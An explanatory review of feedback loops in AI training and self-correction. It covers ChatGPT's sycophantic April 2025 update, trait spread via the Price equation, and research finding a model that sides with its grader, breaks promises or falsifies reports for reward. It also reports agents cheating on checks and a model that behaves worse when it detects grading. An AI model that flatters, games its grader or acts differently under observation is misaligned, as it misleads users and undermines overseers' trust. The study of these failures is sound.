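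Human raters can also introduce errors into the feedback loop. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and online posts, and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run to keep it accurate as GPT-2 changed. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source in most of its summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked mainly for copying, because this was a quick way to confirm a summary's accuracy. Retraining the reward model on newer ratings could not correct this, since those ratings had the same fault. The next section covers ChatGPT's April 2025 update, a later case in which a faulty reward signal affected training.

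Zhou's stress test shows that KL may be a weak indicator of such faults. In the second phase of training, the reward comes mostly from a vote among the model's own answers, weighted by confidence, and the system abstains when the vote is too uncertain. When Zhou flipped 30% of the votes, the error rate on answered questions rose from 7.1% to 9.2%, even though the system abstained more often. The 95th percentile of KL was 0.21, barely above the corridor.

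Entropy has the same limitation, because wrong answers can be as varied as right ones. Yang and colleagues print one of EntroPIC's answers as an example of exploratory reasoning. The problem asks for the sum of the three positive values of *k* for which the function

(x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k) / x

has a minimum at exactly two values of *x*. The model states that the three values are 46, 72 and 122, leaves out the analysis on the grounds that it is too complex, and gives the sum as 240. The sum is correct, but the values are actually 8, 32 and 200. The checker used in training looks only at the final answer, so it would give this response full marks, and the loop would make similar reasoning more likely.

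People could catch this fault by checking the reasoning in a sample of answers. During the sign error in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, raters read explicit text all night and had no way to halt the training. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested letting raters stop training, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

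## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user ratings as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward used in this version's reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's users often rate answers about their own plans and feelings, whereas the raters in the previous section's summarisation experiment had no personal stake in the articles.

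### The update and its withdrawal

ChatGPT ran on the model GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. Developers tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model before launch. The model first learned from example answers, then went through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which might cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The weight given to each signal affected the model's behaviour.

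The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

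The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

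OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May. The two reports leave some doubt about how new the use of ratings was, because the first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of training, while the second calls the reward based on them an addition. In a commentary with the same title as the second report, the blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years.

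### The tests before release

In offline evaluations, OpenAI scored the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made them part of the release process.

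Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and false statements, but used them mainly to track progress.

Expert testers, who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour well, spent time talking to the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no tester explicitly reported it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

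In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage with those of users on the old version. The users who received the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good evaluation scores and satisfied users against a vague unease among some of its testers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was following the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment.

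### Why the A/B test could not expose the bias

Training rewarded the model for answers that users would rate highly, and the A/B test then checked whether they did. If users tend to overrate agreeable answers, that bias affects both the training signal and the test. The other two measures in the A/B test probably shared this bias to some degree, since someone choosing between two answers may also prefer the more flattering one.

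Suppose that users approve of 80% of the old version's answers. The new version is less useful, which by itself would lower approval by 1 point, but its flattery raises approval by 3 points, so the A/B test shows a gain of 2 points. With 1,000 ratings of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, and the gain could be chance. With 100,000 ratings of each, the standard error is 0.18 points, and the gain is too large to be chance. A larger test would therefore have made OpenAI more confident that the new version was better, even though it was less useful.

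In control terms, the ratings were a biased sensor, and a loop with a biased sensor can be stable and still settle in the wrong place. The bias was harmful because users were more generous to one kind of answer than to others. A constant offset like the one in the first section would not have affected training, because reinforcement learning compares answers with one another, and equal generosity to every answer leaves those comparisons unchanged.

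### One faulty update or a repeating loop

OpenAI's reports establish the order of events, the main changes in the update and the general results of the tests, but OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The reports contain no reward weights, no sycophancy scores for the two versions and no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Describing the ratings as a biased sensor is therefore an interpretation, although it fits OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

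Reinforcement learning within the update was certainly a loop, with many rounds of answers, scores and adjustments. A slower loop could run from one release to the next, as users rate the current model and their ratings help to train its successor. The evidence fits a single badly weighted update and does not show this slower loop at work. OpenAI started to withdraw the model about four days after the rollout began, and neither report mentions training another model on the ratings collected in that time. A single change between two versions is also not enough to calculate the slower loop's gain. Later ratings would have pushed the model away from flattery if users tired of it, or further toward it if they came to expect it.

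A later case at OpenAI comes closer to a repeating loop. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. One of the rewards used to train this personality had favoured creature metaphors.

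The habit also spread outside the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a style once a reward has encouraged it, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so goblins became more common again in that model.

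### How a trait spreads through training

Rewards can make a trait more common even if nobody intended to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, published in 1970 to show how a trait's average changes under natural selection.

Give every answer a trait score *s*, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be the average score of the model's answers. A training step changes the probability of each answer by some factor ω, the new probability divided by the old one. The new average of *s* is therefore the old model's average of ω · s. Because probabilities always add up to 1, ω itself averages 1, and subtracting the old average from the new one leaves a covariance:

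change in T = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that show it more likely. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score for the same answer changes when the model changes, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. This term is zero for flattery, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that users approve of 90% of these and 80% of the others. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by ω, its approval rate divided by the average approval rate. Average approval starts at 82%, so ω for flattering answers is 90/82, or about 1.098. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.2 × 0.098, or about 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to about 22% in the first round. Each round multiplies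 the odds of flattery by 90/80, or 1.125, and after 20 rounds about 72% of answers flatter the user.

The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of answers again flatter at the start and that the primary reward multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.85 each round. Suppose also that a side effect of some other change weakens this factor to 0.95.

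| Change to training | Factor on the odds of flattery per round | Flattering answers after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | Almost none |
| User ratings added | 0.956 | 2.6% |
| Primary reward weakened | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Both | 1.069 | 87% |

Either change alone only slows the decline of flattery, but both together push the factor above 1, so flattery grows. OpenAI's account of the April update fits this pattern, but nobody outside the company can check whether the actual values did without its reward weights and sycophancy scores.

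Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and every prompt outside the control group mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Every run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions with eight answers per question, and the researchers ran each condition with three random seeds.

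To measure sycophancy, they asked the model 512 other questions twice, suggesting a different wrong answer each time. They calculated how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and control conditions, the effect was near zero. The Price equation accounted for the total change in each condition to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

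The reward in this experiment was accurate, unlike ChatGPT's user ratings. Sycophancy spread because the suggestion was often right, and copying it may have been easier than arithmetic for such a small model. In the 90% condition, the model would have scored high on a test with questions like those in training, since copying alone gets 90% of them right.

The equation explains a change after it has happened but does not forecast the rest of a training run, because calculating ω requires both the old and the new model. Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training. They also suggest, but did not test, subtracting a penalty for any that spread.

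Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* gave a similar result in an earlier toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate by the end. This is because working out what the scorer rewards helps on every task, unlike a trick that suits only one.

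### Models that follow their grader

A model that flatters may have learned a specific habit that earned good ratings, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what its grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards and supplying that. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because either kind of model then behaves well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code. If *R* is the rate of double quotation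 marks, the measure is

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

where R₁ comes from the copy whose documents said that the grader preferred them and R₂ from the other. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set the two parties against each other because, in earlier trials with only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies to cover three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader trended upwards during training, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively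 little. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

They also tested moral choices. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader wants completion | Broken promises if the grader wants honesty | Ratio of the odds |
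|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late model was therefore honest mostly when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also said the company's leadership wanted the task done.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. They also measured a version that Redwood Research had trained until it cheated on coding tests. For one point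 of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The upward trend comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect may depend on the model or its training, or the method may have failed on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

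These experiments provide little evidence about whether GPT-4o had learned to follow its grader. Their grader was an automatic program that favored the opposite of what users preferred. In the April update, users were among the graders, so a habit of flattery would have looked the same as a strategy of pleasing the grader.

### OpenAI's changes and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a launch. Testers' judgement could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. The company also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In its first report, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

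The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a 2026 OpenAI experiment that bears indirectly on these plans. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered sycophancy, deception, cheating and health. This suggests that a reward can discourage sycophancy without targeting each instance of it, but the number of improved benchmarks does not show how much sycophancy changed.

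In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported the security company Gray Swan's comparison of how often AI agents cheat when they can pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, against 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Cheating on a check and flattering a user both exploit a faulty measurement, but a model can do one without the other. Judging the new release process would require comparing sycophancy in successive versions of ChatGPT, which neither result does.

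### Tests that could have caught the problem

An independent sensor would have measured sycophancy without asking the person being flattered. The paired suggestions in the arithmetic experiment are a good model, because the right answer is known and only the opinion in the prompt changes. Such a test can be small. If the old version gave in to a wrong opinion on 10% of questions and the new one on 15%, the difference with 1,000 questions per version would be more than three times its standard error. The test would not detect a chatbot that fuels someone's anger, because there is no answer key for that. OpenAI would have needed people outside the conversation to judge those replies. Its expert testers came closest to doing this, and some of them noticed that something was off.

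A sycophancy test can fail if the model behaves differently when it detects grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers studied the effects of malformed training tasks by training a version of Claude on the worst ones they could find. This version refused harmful requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal one, but complied with some when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A sycophancy test should therefore include both prompts that look like ordinary conversations and prompts that look like tests.

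Collecting thumbs ratings for more weeks would have repeated the same bias unless users grew tired of the flattery. Asking users a month later whether the advice had been good would come closer to measuring the long-term satisfaction that interested OpenAI, but it would delay every correction that depends on the answer. A gradual rollout is a compromise that causes less delay. OpenAI went from a small test to a service with 500 million weekly users in about a day and recognised the problem two days later, so a pause at a few percent of users might have exposed far fewer people.

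Removing one reward at a time would have tested OpenAI's explanation directly. The company had tried each change separately before combining them, as in the middle rows of the table of invented figures, where flattery stays below 3%. Removing one change from the combined model shows the interaction, because in the table removing either change reduces flattery from 87% to below 3%. Testing three changes this way takes three extra training runs. The comparison also needs an independent measure of sycophancy, because the model trained without the ratings reward would probably have looked worse if judged by thumbs ratings.

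A version of this test without retraining would take less compute. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI traced the source of its models' goblin references by comparing outputs from training that contained creature words with outputs that did not. One reward signal scored the outputs with those words higher than otherwise similar answers. Before the April update, developers could have written pairs of answers that differed only in flattery and scored them with each reward separately. This would have shown which signals favoured flattery and by how much, but not how much training would increase it.

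## Language models that revise their own answers: correction and corruption rates

A language model can revise its answer without further training. A user or program asks the model to check its answer, the model writes a new one, and the process can repeat. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right, so it has to serve as the feedback loop's sensor and detect its own errors.

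Early results were poor. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which prompted models improved their answers to general tasks using their own feedback. Revision worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

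### Correction and corruption

A fall from 191 to 183 conceals how many answers changed in each direction. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two changes. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a fraction *p* of the answers are right beforehand, revision repairs (1 − p) · c of all answers and spoils p · γ of them, so

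change in accuracy = (1 − p) · c − p · γ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of questions as long as the same rule scores the answers before and after. Accuracy rises if

c/γ > p/(1 − p)

Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate exceeds the odds that an answer is already correct. Those odds are 3 to 1 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 to 1 at 95%, so revision has to be far more selective to help an accurate model. At 95%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer.

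GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so its correction rate had to be about 21 times its corruption rate to keep its accuracy from falling. Reitich points out that the correction rate can't be determined from the published totals. Revision corrupted eight more answers than it corrected, and it could have corrected anywhere from zero to nine, so it corrupted between 8 and 17.

Paired records remove this uncertainty. In one of Reitich's experiments, a small open model answered 500 arithmetic problems twice, the second time with another model's worked solution in its prompt. In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests, with or without a helper text written by Mistral.

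| Operation | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 re-solves with Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8%, 67.4% |
| Mistral re-solves with Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6%, 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 revises working programs alone | None to correct | 28 of 357 | 100%, 92% |
| Llama 3.2 revises them with Mistral's text | None to correct | 100 of 357 | 100%, 72% |

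The helper text more than tripled the damage to working programs. It may also have helped repair broken ones, but the experiment didn't include any.

Even the order of the options can change the rates. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 choose among them. Qwen chose the original answer 79% of the time when it was listed first. Shuffling the list cut this to 28%, raised the correction rate from about 26% to 35%, and raised the corruption rate from about 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates therefore depend on the procedure and the questions, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure them again.

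### Repeated revision

Suppose that both rates stay the same in every round. Adding the one-round change to the current accuracy gives

p(t+1) = (1 − c − γ) · p(t) + c

This has the same form as the recommender loop in the first section, with a loop gain of 1 − c − γ and a fixed point of c/(c + γ). It is a two-state Markov model, because every answer is either right or wrong and its chance of changing depends only on which it is now.

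With *c* at 0.20 and γ at 0.05, the limit is 80% and the loop gain is 0.75.

| Round | Model that starts at 90% | Model that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% |

The same revision procedure lowers one model's accuracy and raises the other's. Rearranging the break-even condition shows that revision improves accuracy exactly when p < c/(c + γ), where p is the accuracy before revision, c is the correction rate, and γ is the corruption rate.

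Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. At 80% accuracy, each round corrupts 5% of the right answers and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. Each of these groups is 4% of all answers, so accuracy stays constant while 8% of answers switch between right and wrong every round.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same curve in different notation:

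Acc(t) = Upp − αᵗ · (Upp − Acc(0))

where Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS. CL is the probability that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − γ, and CS is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is *c*. Substituting these gives a limit of c/(c + γ) and a loop gain of 1 − c − γ. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but a model that starts above it approaches it from above.

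Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend revising only while c/γ is above p/(1 − p), and call this condition a stability threshold. The name is misleading, because the threshold marks the accuracy at which revision stops raising accuracy, not the point at which the loop becomes unstable. Both models in the table are in stable loops, although the one at 90% does not meet the condition. Because c and γ are probabilities, 1 − c − γ always lies between −1 and 1, and the loop converges unless both rates are 0, in which case no answer ever changes, or both are 1, in which case every answer flips in every round. A higher corruption rate lowers the accuracy at which the loop settles, but it also makes the loop settle faster as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

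### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round of revision, predicted the rest of the accuracy curve, and compared it with five real rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. For Llama3-8B, they also replaced the first answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were correct, and accuracy approached the same value from every starting point. The prompt in each round contained only the latest answer, so the model had no record of earlier rounds, which helps keep the rates constant.

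Rates can also drift because questions differ. Suppose that a model gets 40% of questions wrong and never spoils a right answer. Half of the wrong answers each have a 0.4 probability of being fixed per round, and the other half can never be fixed. The measured correction rate falls from 0.20 in the first round to 0.15 in the second and 0.11 in the third, because the unfixable answers make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Accuracy levels off at 80%, whereas a constant correction rate of 0.20 would eventually bring it to 100%. The two accuracy curves differ by more than 8 percentage points after five rounds, so the close fit that Yang and colleagues found suggests that their questions varied less than in this example.

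Reitich tested whether correction and corruption rates predict accuracy on new tasks, using arithmetic problems that varied in how deeply their operations were nested. When Mistral re-solved problems with Llama 3.2's solutions, rates from two sets of problems predicted accuracy on a third set with the same mix of depths, with an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted the third set so that only one depth counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Estimating the rates separately for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points.

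Real questions seldom come with a label like depth. On GSM8K, Reitich found that six features, including question length and number of sentences, only weakly separated questions with different correction and corruption rates.

Chains of different operations need one more assumption. If the first step has rates c₁ and γ₁ and the second has c₂ and γ₂, a wrong answer ends up right with probability

c₁ · (1 − γ₂) + (1 − c₁) · c₂

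The first term covers answers that the first step corrects and the second step leaves alone. The second term covers answers that only the second step corrects. The formula assumes that the second step treats all wrong answers alike, whether they were wrong from the start or the first step made them wrong. Reitich tested this on a chain in which Mistral re-solved each problem with Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 then checked and repaired the result. Within one sample, the combined rates were close to the measured ones on average, though one probability was off by 13 percentage points for one group of tasks.

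Final accuracy was harder to predict on a new sample. Rates combined across tasks overestimated it by 12 points on pairs of linear equations, and using separate rates for each kind of task reduced the error to 2 points. A developer who wants to add a second reviewer should therefore measure the whole chain, since measuring its steps separately gives only a rough forecast.

### Liu and Meng's results and the verify-first prompt

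Liu and Meng measured intrinsic self-correction in seven models on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multistep reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 lost 1.8 points, and the other three models also lost accuracy. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of about 0.2%, according to *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), another version of the same paper.

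The sharp limit near a 0.5% corruption rate is probably specific to these models and datasets. Revision improves accuracy only if the corruption rate is below c · (1 − p)/p, where c is the correction rate and p is the model's initial accuracy. With a correction rate of 10%, that threshold is about 0.5% for a model that is right 95% of the time, but 5.4% for one that is right 65% of the time. We would therefore expect a limit near 0.5% for strong models on questions they mostly answer correctly. In other experiments, models with much higher corruption rates have gained from revision.

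Liu and Meng then tried to lower the corruption rate with a verify-first prompt, which has the model check its existing answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and its accuracy went from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models whose corruption rate was already below the boundary. Because only the prompt changed, these results are good evidence that corruption caused the loss.

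A gain of 0.2 points also means that the loop now had little effect. If γ is zero and *c* is above zero, then under the model accuracy eventually reaches 100%, at a speed set by *c*. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but that substantial gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

A cautious prompt can eliminate both corrections and corruptions. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) told OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The same 533 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers were right before and after revision. But with a similar instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed more than half of its answers and gained about 25 points.

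Telling a model that its answer is wrong can lower its accuracy. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that chemistry models that were told their answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected about 6% of their wrong ones. At these rates, the message raises accuracy only if the model is initially right less than about a fifth of the time.

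### Can a model find its own errors?

Better models may have less to gain from revision, both because they have more right answers to lose and because their remaining errors may be the ones they are least able to recognise. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared five models with people who did the same tasks twice. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points on the second pass, while people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. On a second task, guessing the star rating of a film review, every model's squared error grew, by between 5% and 29%, while people's average squared error fell by 18%. People changed their answers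 less often than the models did, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information amounts to generating another answer, because a model's first answer tells it nothing new about the question. That would follow if the model had already worked out everything the question implies, but a model that stopped too early can still improve its answer by thinking for longer.

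In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) varied the number of tokens that models could write before their final answer. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same challenge every time: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge followed both right and wrong answers, so it gave no information about whether an answer was right. The last column gives c/(c + γ), the accuracy below which revision improves results.

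| Model and test | Tokens allowed | First accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 | 77% |
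| OLMo-2-7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

Allowing more tokens in the second turn raised the correction rate far more than the corruption rate. Revising may have contributed little to this gain, because Lee read the first answer directly from the model's probabilities for the four options, before the model had written any reasoning. The second turn was therefore its first chance to reason about the question. The experiment did not test giving the model 1,024 tokens for its first answer, which might have produced the same gain without a challenge.

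Still, models seem to have some ability to correct errors, which they do not use unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors in models' own answers and found an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5% in 14 models without built-in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3%. According to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, models that reason at length before answering gain little from further revision.

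Lee also tried to suppress corruption by adding a fixed vector to one layer of Qwen3-4B while it answered without reasoning. With a strong enough vector, the corruption rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. The intervention made the model less likely to change any answer, whereas improving accuracy would have required a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

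### CyberCorrect

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) designs the revision loop as a control system, with an error detector as its sensor. GPT-4 writes an answer, and the detector scores it for error from 0 to 1 without access to the correct solution. The score combines three signals: how much five fresh attempts disagree, the lowest confidence the model states for any step, and whether the model finds a step that does not follow from the one before. If the score is above 0.3, the detector classifies the likely error as faulty arithmetic, a gap in the logic or a false premise. The model then receives an instruction for that type of error, for example to recompute a particular step.

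The loop stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 in a round, or after three rounds. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version. If the answer switches and then switches back, the system chooses the version with the lowest score.

Wu and colleagues use nearly the same quantities to evaluate the loop. Their convergence rate is the share of tasks on which the score changed by less than 0.05 in the last round. The overshoot rate is the share on which the score rose by more than 0.1 at any point, and the oscillation rate is the share on which the answer changed and then changed back. They compared CyberCorrect with several other methods, including a generic request to reconsider and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its own answer.

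| Method | Accuracy | Convergence rate | Overshoot rate | Oscillation rate | Right answers corrupted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 58.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Request to reconsider | 61.2% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 18% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 71.4% | 13.9% | 8.4% | 16% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 81.2% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 12% |

The last column is calculated here from the accuracies and the paper's correction rates of 32.4%, 58.3% and 68.7%, assuming that every method started from the same answers. CyberCorrect corrected 68.7% of the 41.6% of answers that were initially wrong, which by itself would have raised accuracy to 87.0%. Accuracy reached only 79.8%, so revision must have made 7.2% of all answers wrong, or 12% of those that were initially right.

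Wu and colleagues report that CyberCorrect reduced overshoot by 41% compared with Chain-of-Verification, but corruption fell by only about a fifth. The reductions differ because overshoot is calculated from the system's own error score. If the detector wrongly gives a worse answer a lower error score, the loop appears to improve. On 100 human-labelled tasks, the score correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of error severity, which is useful but leaves room for many such mistakes. The convergence rate also favours CyberCorrect by design, because its loop stops when it meets the criterion that defines convergence.

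The accuracy figures do not depend on the error score, and they show a clear gain. Accuracy was 73.4%, 78.2% and 79.8% with a maximum of one, two and three rounds. The third round added about a third as much as the second, which resembles the curve for constant rates. Allowing a fourth round lowered accuracy slightly, to 79.6%. By the break-even rule, a model already right on more than about 85% of such tasks would lose accuracy at CyberCorrect's overall rates.

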